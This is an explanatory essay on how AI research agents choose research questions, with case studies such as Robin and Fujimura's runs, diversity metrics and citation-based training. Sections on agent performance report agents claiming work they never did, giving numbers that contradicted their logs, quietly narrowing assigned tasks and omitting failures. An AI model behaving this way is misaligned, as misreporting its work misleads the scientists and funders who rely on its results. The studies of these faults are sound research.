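# How automated research agents should choose which problems to work on

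## What choosing a research problem involves, and why cheap research does not remove the choice

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project itself, such as reading the literature, running experiments, analysing data and writing up the result. Problem selection means deciding which research question to work on. Scientists have always chosen problems through some mixture of curiosity, funding rules, career pressure and guesses about what is feasible. Research agents now do much of the work that follows this choice, and some also make part of the choice.

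*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the hypotheses' probabilities. Most current agents run on large language models instead, so a scientist can state a goal in ordinary English and let the system break it into steps.

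By late 2026 researchers can hand over literature search, data analysis and programming, as Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude. They add that agents are most efficient where someone can check the result against a criterion fixed beforehand. Whole projects are harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine leading agents 15 open problems each, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists supplied the original papers, an unpublished direction for a follow-up to each, and the conditions the follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own logs. The agents differed a lot: GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the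 nine agents never passed it. (GPT-6-Astra was also the automated judge, so its own score deserves some caution.)

### One system, step by step

Robin is a system for finding new uses for existing drugs, built by FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). A person types in the name of a disease. In the main demonstration this was dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

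1. Robin wrote general questions about the disease and sent them to Crow, a literature-search agent. From 151 papers it drafted ten mechanisms that might cause the damage.
2. For each mechanism, Crow reported on an assay, meaning a laboratory test that could show whether a drug acts on it. A language model compared the reports in pairs and ranked them. The winning strategy was to help cells at the back of the eye engulf more debris.
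3. After a review of about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Another search agent, Falcon, wrote a longer evaluation of each, and a language model ranked the drugs on scientific rationale, pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies.
4. People took over. They tested the top five candidates, and they swapped the debris that Robin had suggested for fluorescent beads, which were easier to get.
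5. They uploaded the measurements to Finch, a data-analysis agent. Finch's conclusions can vary between runs on identical data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and merge them into a consensus.
6. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment and a new list of drugs.

In the second round, people tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which Japan had already approved for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Both analyses found an increase, but the gap matters when deciding whether to spend more money on the drug. *Nature* published the Robin work in May 2026, and Nature Asia noted that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

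### The area, the question and the report

A run like this involves three decisions, and calling it "autonomous" doesn't distinguish between them. The first is which area to study, here macular degeneration. The second is which question to ask within that area, such as whether a particular drug makes these cells engulf more material. The third is which results to report.

People nearly always set the research area. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses, starting from a research goal that a scientist writes. *OpenScientist*, a biomedical agent that runs ten research cycles by default, starts from a scientist's typed query. The scientist usually has a funder. National governments pay for and steer most public research, and private companies account for around 60% of health research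 and development, according to an estimate cited in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020).

Many in the field expect people to keep choosing the problems. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect human researchers to remain central to framing problems, and King thinks people are still better at spotting which questions are important rather than merely tractable. Neither judgement rests on a head-to-head test. A few experiments, including *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), give the agent more of the choice, and the next section covers them.

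Scientists and agents share the choice of question within a research area, and the split differs between systems. At Chalmers University of Technology, an agent given existing knowledge about brewer's yeast picks out promising questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. But the project's senior author, Ross King, says in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the scientist can either select the hypothesis for each round or let the agent pursue its own. Its designers favour human selection because, they say, language models have had less success at generating hypotheses than at coding or reviewing literature. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) similarly criticises fully autonomous agents for exploring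 a narrow range of ideas and then pursuing the nearest improvement.

An agent can also change the question after a person has chosen it. One recurring weakness Lee and colleagues found in the records of their agents' work was that agents narrowed the task on their own initiative. A scientist who reads only the finished paper may not notice that it answers a narrower question than the one they set.

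In the most automated systems, software decides what to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two such systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selection step five candidate results, ranked by performance on training and validation data. Then they reversed the candidates' scores on the held-out test data, changing nothing else. A sound procedure would ignore the change, because test data are meant for checking a choice already made. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate nearly half the time. This happened because the developers had included test scores among the inputs to the scoring step.

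Reporting affects problem selection because researchers use published results to decide what to work on next. If an agent leaves out its failures, other groups will spend money repeating them. These omissions are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor detected this and related faults with 53.7% accuracy, close to chance, when it saw only the papers, and with 81.5% accuracy when it also had the logs and code.

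### What stays scarce

If an agent can study a question for a few dollars, studying everything instead of choosing can be reasonable in parts of mathematics and computer science. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate solution in these fields costs almost nothing, so a program can propose many answers, score them all and keep the best, and that this approach has brought progress on questions mathematicians had left unsettled for decades. In biomedicine, agents still have to choose, because each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

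Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made hypotheses abundant, while testing them remains physical, institutional and slow. In one of its cases, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He picked two from his own reading, and the agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, and two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs is a tiny sample, so this is weak evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert. But nobody could have known which list was better without testing them, and the laboratory could not test every existing drug, so it still had to choose which ones to try.

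Google DeepMind sells AI and asks governments to pay for wider access to agents, so it stands to gain from the remedy it proposes. But Santoro (2026), a sceptic about investment in AI drug discovery, reaches much the same diagnosis from the cost of medicines. Insilico Medicine reports going from a chosen biological target to a drug candidate in about eighteen months for roughly $2.6 million. Human trials then cost an average of about $4 million for a first safety study, $13 million for a first test of whether the drug works, and $20 million or often far more for a large confirmatory trial. Santoro also cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. They passed the safety stage 80 to 90% of the time, against a historical norm of about half, but in the first test of efficacy they did no better than the industry's usual 40% or so. The sample is too small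 to settle the matter, but the results fit the idea that agents have sped up the design of molecules more than the understanding of disease.

Automated laboratories should help, and Google DeepMind is among the companies building them. But they are expensive to build, suit only some fields so far, and cannot make a cell line grow faster.

Expert attention is scarce too. Even in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof, somebody still has to understand it. Thang Luong, who led one of Google DeepMind's mathematics systems, warns of "proof indigestion". Automated checking saves experts some of this work once an expert has written down what would count as success. The automated judge that Lee and colleagues used took 63 hours to grade papers that had taken the agents 1,943 hours to produce. But ten scientists had supplied the conditions it graded against and made 112 corrections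 to the drafts of the tasks and grading rules.

Selection matters more when ideas are easier to produce. A laboratory that can test five drugs a month gains more from a good ranking when it has 30 candidates than when it has six. Long before computers, the philosopher C. S. Peirce argued that hypotheses are so numerous, and verifying each one takes so many resources, that "Economy would override every other consideration". Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) quote him in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. They also worry that scientists' criteria for what is worth pursuing can drift towards whatever AI makes easy without anyone deciding that they should, because those criteria are mostly tacit.

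### Three ways to rank the same problems

Writing the criteria down raises the question of whose criteria they are. Private value is what a project earns for whoever pays for it. Scientific prestige is the publications, citations and standing it brings the researcher. Social value is its benefit to everyone, including people who will never pay for it or cite it.

People can choose different research problems without any of them being wrong about the science. Suppose a laboratory can take on one project, on either colon cancer or malaria. A drug company would probably choose colon cancer, because patients in rich countries, or their insurers, can pay for a new treatment. A researcher in a middle-income country who needs citations for promotion also has a reason to prefer colon cancer. A health ministry in a country with a lot of malaria would choose malaria.

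Researchers need a common unit to compare social value across diseases. One disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. The burden of a disease is its total DALYs, which is the sum of the years people lose by dying early and the severity-weighted years they live with the illness. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures health gained, with a year in full health counted as 1 and a year at half quality as 0.5. A useful treatment averts DALYs and adds QALYs, but the two units use weights derived by different methods, so a figure in one cannot be converted exactly into the other.

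Yegros-Yegros and colleagues compared the global burden of 134 diseases in 2010, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), with the number of papers published on them from 2010 to 2014. Diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease, made up 13% of the burden but accounted for 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost entirely in poorer countries, such as malaria and diarrhoeal diseases, made up 14% of the burden but accounted for 4% of the papers. Large drug companies and public research had a very similar focus. The evidence on prestige is more mixed. The most prestigious quarter of journals did not discernibly favour rich-country diseases, but in middle-income countries, papers on the diseases of poorer countries received substantially fewer citations. Papers are a rough measure of research effort, and these are more than a decade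 old.

Research also should not follow disease burden alone. As the same study notes, some deaths in childbirth happen because existing care does not reach the mother, and more biology research will not prevent those deaths.

### A basic ranking formula

A usable ranking has to combine the size of a problem with the odds of solving it, the cost, and what would have happened anyway. In its simplest form:

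priority = (p × B × N) ÷ C

Here p is the probability of success, B is the benefit if the project succeeds, N is the chance that nobody else would solve the problem soon, and C is the cost of the scarce inputs.

The probability p has to be the chance of the outcome that produces the benefit. If the benefit is a treatment, p is the chance of passing the cell tests, the animal tests and every stage of human trials. That chance is the product of the chances at each stage, and a promising result in cell tests raises only one of them.

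B should be in a unit that allows comparison, such as DALYs averted, and should count only the people the result would reach. Existing agents tend to leave this term out. Gottweis and colleagues report that, by default, the criteria Co-Scientist's hypotheses must meet include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Plausibility and testability are relevant to p, and novelty is somewhat relevant to N. None of the four measures how many people a correct hypothesis would help, although a scientist can add that as a preference.

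N brings in counterfactual impact, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. Good scientific work can have very little of it, as a case in Google DeepMind's essay shows. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days the top-ranked of its five answers matched theirs. This was an impressive test of the tool, but it had almost no counterfactual impact on microbiology because the team already had the answer, which would have saved them years of work if they had received it ten years earlier.

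"Soon" needs a date, and a more careful formula would replace N with how many years earlier the project would produce the answer. Research agents probably lower N for the questions they handle best, since any other laboratory can ask the same model the same question.

C is the term most likely to mislead. If an operator counts only computing costs, projects that never leave the computer will look cheap, and so will drug candidates that need a $20 million trial before they help anyone. The denominator should measure whatever is scarce, which may be bench time, trial money or the hours of the few people able to check the answer.

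The formula also gives a failed project a value of zero, which is too harsh, because a clear negative result can change what people do next. The section on ranking research by expected benefit per dollar covers this as "value of information". Whoever uses the formula must also choose whose benefit to count in B. A company can enter its profits and a university department its citations, and both will get a consistent ranking. N can also depend on whose benefit is counted. A firm that beats a rival to a patent by one month may collect the whole reward, while patients get the drug one month sooner.

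## What agents choose when they are left to choose

Most agents never have to rank problems as that formula requires, because somebody gives them a goal. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University left most of the choice to the agent. A person sets the research area in a sentence or two, and the agent writes candidate questions and picks one. Fujimura reports every run, including the weak ones.

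### How the agent picked its question

Four AI systems took part in each run. A management agent filled in the instructions, started the session and restarted it after interruptions. A research agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, formed the question, did the study and wrote the paper. A critic, GPT-6-Astra, commented once on the shortlist. A reviewer running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis from the records, and the research agent revised the paper. Everything except the language models ran on one laptop, and the research agent had 12 hours to produce a draft.

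In their final form, the instructions set out this procedure:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and mark them as obvious. They can still win, but they score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. For each, look outside computer science for people who cannot make some judgement because they lack what the technology provides. Write at least twelve more questions this way.
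3. Put every question through six checks.
4. Search for earlier work on the top five, try out the top three, and score every question from 1 to 5 on seven scales.
5. Send the top five to the critic without their scores, and decide which comments to accept.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The other two scales, feasibility and strength of verification, do not count towards the total, but the agent has to narrow any question that scores 2 or less on feasibility.

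Four of the six checks can lead to a question being revised. They cover whether the study needs the new technology, whether someone has already applied it to the same problem, whether the answer simply follows from the definitions or from how the data came about, and whether public records exist against which to check the AI's judgements. A question is rejected if it fails either of the other two checks. The agent must be able to get hold of the technology or its outputs, and it must be clear which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer.

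That last check is useful because a question whose answer would change nobody's decision has little social value. But the scoring weakens this check, because impact contributes at most 5 of the 25 points, while novelty, non-obviousness and unpredictability, which all reward surprise in some way, contribute up to 15. The agent also adds the scores, whereas the formula in the previous section multiplies its terms, so a surprising question that would help almost nobody can outscore a useful one. The agent does the checking and scoring itself, and nothing in the system enforces either.

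### Thirteen drafts of the instructions

Fujimura arrived at this procedure after 13 development runs, rewriting the instructions between runs. The instructions about the research area changed most, and the candidate questions changed with them. The counts below depend on Fujimura's own classification of the candidates.

| Research area in the instructions | Runs | Candidates about societal problems | Examples of studies chosen |
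|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 of 2 | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
| Computer science | 2–10 | 6 of 121 | Caches, document retrieval, tools for coding agents |
| Any field, with a hint towards societal problems | 11 | 14 of 15 | Monitoring of PFAS in drinking water |
| The same hint, starting from recent technologies | 12–13 | 30 of 32 | Wastewater surveillance, translation of weather warnings |

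The agent in the first run came closest to choosing without guidance of any here. It thought of two questions, chose an exact calculation in classical probability, and finished in about 12 minutes of a three-hour limit.

Smaller changes in wording also seemed to affect which topics agents chose within computer science. When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, 16 of Claude Opus 5.5's 19 candidates were about research practice or the behaviour of AI models. In run 10, seven of GPT-6.1-sol's 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had placed limits of this kind on the run, so the agent appears to have taken these topics from its own working conditions.

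The largest shift came at run 11, when Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added one sentence suggesting themes such as discovering societal problems through open data or proposing tools to help solve them. The model was the same as in the previous two runs. Fourteen of its 15 candidates now concerned societal problems in areas such as water, energy, food and health, and it switched from studying workflow caches to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

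The one-sentence hint may have set the agent's agenda, but the same version of the instructions also included a rule against drawing topics from its resource limits and named people working on the problem as the readers. Each version got only one or two runs. Fujimura also didn't try removing the field without adding the hint, so nobody knows what the agent would have chosen without a suggestion. Still, the candidates followed the hint closely in all three later runs, with two different models, and an effect this large is worth testing properly. Changing one sentence and comparing the results could also serve as an audit test, which a later section discusses.

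The choice of model may matter too. In run 13, Claude Opus 5.5 worked from nearly the same Japanese instructions that GPT-6.1-sol had used in run 12. Fourteen of its 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while none of GPT-6.1-sol's did. Someone who picks a model for its price or speed could therefore be deciding which country's problems it studies without noticing.

### Five runs with the instructions fixed

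Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, froze them and reported five runs. One was a pilot, which Fujimura decided to count in place of the last planned run after seeing three of the later results. Fujimura discloses this in the paper. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment. The largest group, with 17 questions, was the environment itself. Another 14 were about disasters or water, and 12 were about farming or food. Health accounted for only seven, the same number as transport and welfare, and as resources and materials. The remaining 13 covered public services, energy and cultural heritage.

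The five questions they chose covered a much narrower range of topics, and none was about health. One was whether satellite data can flag yearly changes in tree cover across the United States. Another was how tightly published weather forecasts constrain the chance that several places get too hot at once. A third was how best to sample Swiss farmland to track changes in crop diversity. The last two were about wetlands: how to choose training examples so that a map includes small ones, and whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns.

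Four of the five studies used annual satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of how each patch of land looked over a year. One set of these, AlphaEarth, was on the list of new technologies in every run, although the agent had instructions not to look at earlier runs. Both wetland studies used the same US inventory.

Much of this repetition comes from the procedure. The agent needed a recent technology whose outputs are public, and public records to check them against, and few resources offer both. In the final run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether general sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it could not get the software or its outputs. That was sensible for an agent with a laptop, but the reason is unrelated to how much the answer would matter.

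The critic made 119 comments over the five runs, and the agents accepted 89 of them at least in part. None of the comments changed which question an agent chose. That is not very surprising, because the rules barred agents from basing decisions on the critic's rankings or its suggestions for new topics. The comments did improve the studies. In the Swiss study, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same computer-classified map, which would have hidden the map's errors, and a comment led it to switch to farmers' own declarations.

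The results were modest. In the Swiss study, predicting no change beat every sampling method at every budget. In the second wetland study, scrambled satellite data made about as much difference as the real data. Each paper measured agreement with published labels or forecasts rather than the outcome in the field that had motivated the question.

Two more models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each finished paper twice. On a ten-point scale for strong venues, Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse's 4.1. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse did so in three of its ten reviews and rated the rest borderline. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for the main track of a top conference or journal. Out of 5, Gemini gave the research questions 3.2 and novelty 3.0, and Muse gave them 3.4 and 2.2. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the main answer was rated partly predictable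 from the study's design. The agents had scored their own candidates for unpredictability, so either they missed this when scoring or the other candidates were worse.

These ratings come from AI models that nobody had calibrated against human reviewers, and Fujimura had planned a human evaluation but not yet carried it out. The runs show that an agent can take a broad area, find a question and finish a checkable paper without research advice. They are much weaker evidence that it will find an important question.

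### 219,655 ideas, five papers at a time

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested far more agents on a narrower task. It combined five agent designs, including versions of Co-Scientist, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist, with five language models. In each run, the agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose one new research idea. All but the simplest design could also search for other papers available at the time. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind.

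To compare ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the question and method from each. They converted these into a vector, a list of numbers, using a method that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical texts have distance 0. They built four measures from this distance.

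**Exploration breadth** is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area:

breadth = [2 ÷ (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

Here n is the number of ideas, eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of two of them, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over every pair.

**Exploration distance** is how far an idea lies from the centre of its five starting papers. It equals 1 − e · c, where e is the idea's vector and c is the average of the papers' vectors, both scaled to length 1.

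**Frontier alignment** is the share of a field's top keywords that appear anywhere in the agents' ideas. The top keywords are the 10% that appear most often in the field's papers the following year.

**Potential impact** has to be measured indirectly, because an unpublished idea has no citations. Tang and Yang took the 20 human papers nearest to each idea and averaged their citation scores. A paper's score is log(1 + its citations), minus the average of that quantity for other papers from the same area and year.

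| Measure | Agents | Humans | Human papers used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one starting paper |
| Frontier alignment | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one starting paper |
| Potential impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one starting paper |

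Humans came out ahead on all four, and in almost every field. Mathematics was the exception, with no significant gap in breadth or impact.

The study's more important result for problem selection is that only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question not found in the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, the starting papers were about helping neural networks learn from distant connections in a graph. All five agent designs proposed another architecture for this, under names such as PolyWalker and GraphMamba. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

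The experiment probably exaggerates how closely agents stick to what they read. In the simplest design, the prompt told agents to propose an idea "grounded in the literature above", which is an instruction to stay fairly close. The human authors had no such instruction, and their papers were included if they cited even one of the five, perhaps only for a technique. Ideas were also judged new only by comparison with those five papers. That standard is easy for methods to meet and odd for questions, since a person given five abstracts on graph learning would probably propose something about graph learning too.

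Most of the models were small. Four had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-5.4 accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 attempted runs, all of them starting from 2022 papers. GPT-5.4 matched human papers on potential impact (0.472 against 0.464), but its ideas were the most tightly bunched of any model's, with a breadth of 0.518. This is some evidence against the hope that better models will choose more varied ideas on their own. Its frontier alignment was only 7.3%, but this figure is hard to interpret because a small pool of ideas covers fewer keywords, and the matching human papers reached only 14.2%.

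More seriously, frontier alignment and potential impact reward popularity. An agent that proposes a useful study of a neglected disease will lose marks on frontier alignment if few other researchers write about that disease next year, and on potential impact if earlier papers on it attracted few citations. The first section reported that papers on the diseases of poorer countries attract fewer citations in middle-income countries. A low score on these measures is therefore no evidence that an agent chose a problem of low social value. The same objection applies to training agents on citations, the subject of the next section.

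The impact measure is also unreliable. When Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers, its correlation with the papers' actual citation scores was 0.155, so it predicts very little about any single idea. They describe the human figure in two ways, once as the later papers' actual citation scores and once as an average over those papers' neighbours. If the first description is right, the table compares two different quantities. The overall agent score of 0.387 is also lower than the scores of all five agent designs, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. Using the average of those five scores instead would shrink the gap with humans from 0.105 to about 0.07.

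Breadth doesn't have the popularity problem, and it is relevant to the counterfactual term, N, in the formula. If agents in different laboratories propose similar projects, each project is more likely to be done even if one agent skips it. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested whether using different models prevents this overlap. They asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers in materials science and biology, then used a diversity score to estimate how many distinct hypotheses each batch contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten models to only 3.6. In biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

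So two laboratories that buy models from rival AI companies may still pursue much the same ideas. But the test compared models only with one another, and every hypothesis in a batch had to extend the same paper, so ten scientists given that task might also overlap a good deal.

### The pull of available data

Scientists who use AI as a tool show a similar pattern. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to focus on AI as a tool rather than as the object of study. They trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and recognise papers that used AI, and checked it against expert labels. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75%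 of the total.

The study measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a 768-dimensional space according to its topic. In each field, it drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical batch of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The distance to the farthest paper is sensitive to outliers, but a second measure also showed AI papers concentrated on fewer problems. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working separately on one popular topic.

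Individual scientists had a career incentive to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Most of that gap probably reflects who takes up AI. But when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar citation counts in their first three years, those who then started using AI still had 24% more citations a year by their tenth year.

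Hao and colleagues checked several explanations for why AI would narrow the range of topics. The share of a topic's papers that used AI had almost no correlation with how often the topic's other papers had been cited, or with funders' priorities. It did correlate with how much data the topic had, at 0.24 in the machine-learning era before 2015, 0.36 in the deep-learning era, and 0.43 from 2023 onwards. But they measured data crudely, by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. Papers that use AI probably contain those words more often anyway, which would produce some correlation even if data had no influence on the choice of topic.

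Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, sorted 227 million scholarly works by a different method and also found AI-based research concentrated in a few topics. They used the same database, OpenAlex, so their result is not fully independent confirmation. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were 16 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, but only 5 points more likely to introduce new terms. Research can contain many novel combinations and still cover few subjects, which also fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents mostly bring new methods to old questions.

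Bisht and colleagues argue that research agents inherit scientists' pull towards problems with plenty of data. Machine-learning methods need a numerical score to optimise and usually a lot of data, so scientists who want to use them drift towards problems that offer both, then hand those problems to agents. Bisht and colleagues call this technology push, where researchers start from a tool and look for uses, as opposed to demand pull, where they start from a need. They call the underlying mistake the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. People who make this mistake measure what is easy to measure and end up treating what they cannot quantify as if it did not exist.

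The main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a solid-state battery. Software can generate candidate materials to meet whatever target a scientist specifies, and one obvious target is how well the material conducts ions. But a usable electrolyte must also stay stable where it touches the electrodes and be practical to make in bulk, and people may care whether it can be recycled. An agent told to maximise conductivity has no reason to notice that manufacturing is the real obstacle.

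The argument is plausible, but Hao and colleagues' figures don't fully support it. They describe how people chose topics, mostly before language models existed, so applying them to autonomous agents is an inference. Fujimura's runs are more direct evidence, and they show agents crowding around a few public datasets. But Fujimura's procedure told the agent to start with a list of new technologies and then find problems for them, so it was instructed to follow a technology-push approach. An agent that started with a list of unmet needs might choose quite differently, and neither Fujimura nor Tang and Yang tried that.

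Choosing a data-rich problem can also be reasonable. An agent with a laptop and no laboratory has almost no chance of answering a question for which no data exist, so p in the formula is close to zero however large the benefit. But when thousands of agents make the same choice, they add more data to problems that are already well studied, and problems with little data fall further behind.

If so, supplying the missing data should change what researchers study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, offers a test because it predicted structures for huge numbers of proteins that nobody had examined experimentally. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures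 in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, interpret the same episode in the opposite way. Among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well, new experimental structures rose by 41%, but follow-up work on proteins that scientists had already studied rose by 64%. They conclude that experiments moved closer to existing knowledge. Both studies could be right, because Hill and Stein found an increase in research that builds on protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans counted the experiments that determine them. However, Sun and colleagues also counted experimental structures and reached a more hopeful conclusion.

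Hill and Stein's result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants agents to work on neglected problems, because it suggests that a funder could draw research towards a subject by paying for data about it. But Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had followed the basic research to these less-studied proteins.

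## Training agents to prefer cited or surprising ideas

Developers can change what an agent aims for by training it to prefer certain ideas or by giving it a score to maximise as it searches. They have tried citations and statistical surprise as scores. A computer can calculate either for thousands of ideas without asking anyone.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures that impact in citations.

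They started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, a public archive, up to the end of 2024. They paired papers that appeared at about the same time in the same subcategory, such as computer vision or fluid dynamics. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 40 and 25 citations could form a pair, while papers with 40 and 30 could not. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

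Without the matching, a model could do well just by learning that older papers have had longer to collect citations and that researchers in some fields cite more than those in others.

Tong and colleagues then trained several open language models as judges. Each model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the average of the eight.

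The test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. The largest judge built on the newer Qwen3 models scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference between the two could be chance.

On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the same judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7%. It did nearly as well on papers that appeared after the release of the model it was built on, so memorization alone can't explain its accuracy. But Tong and colleagues took these citation counts in July 2026, when the oldest papers had been out for about a year and a half. The result shows that the judge can predict early popularity, which may differ from long-term impact.

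### From verdicts to a reward

New ideas have no citations to count, so Tong and colleagues used the judge's verdicts instead. They trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to read the title and abstract of a recent paper and propose follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea in a batch with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

rᵢ = [1 ÷ (G − 1)] × Σ s(i, j)

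Here G is the number of ideas in the batch, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge expects idea i to get more citations than idea j and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the other ideas.

Suppose the starting paper is about reading chest X-rays with AI, and Thinker proposes four follow-ups. Four ideas make six comparisons, which might come out like this:

| Idea | Wins against | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. A general model for all medical images | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1 |
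| B. A benchmark for existing models | C, D | 2/3 |
| C. A way to reduce computing costs | D | 1/3 |
| D. A trial on old X-ray machines in rural clinics | none | 0 |

Training would then make ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely, even if D would help the most patients. The average reward in a batch is always one half, so the best of four useless ideas still earns a high reward. (The real batches had eight ideas and 28 comparisons.)

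Three other language models compared ideas from the larger Thinker and its untrained version to predict which would get more citations, and the trained version won 81.5% of the time. The judge makes the same prediction during training. Much of that gain did not depend on citation data, because training with a judge that had never learned from the citation pairs already gave a win rate of 73.0%. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas.

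### What the citation reward leaves out

Both papers in a pair come from the same subcategory, so the reward contains no information about whether, for example, a typical project in fluid dynamics is worth more than one in genomics. Thinker doesn't have to choose between fields either, since it starts from a highly cited paper that Tong and colleagues selected. Its instructions allow it to carry an idea into another field, but the judge's training included no comparisons between fields.

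Matching papers by subcategory removes differences in popularity between fields, but the judge still compares topics within a field. The arXiv subcategory for quantitative methods in biology, for example, could include papers on both colon cancer and malaria. If the colon cancer papers collect more citations, the reward will favour colon cancer.

Citations also record only the use of a result by people who write papers. A nurse or farmer who uses a result doesn't cite it. A useful negative result may get very few citations. Papers tend to collect citations in crowded fields, where someone else is likely to solve the problem anyway.

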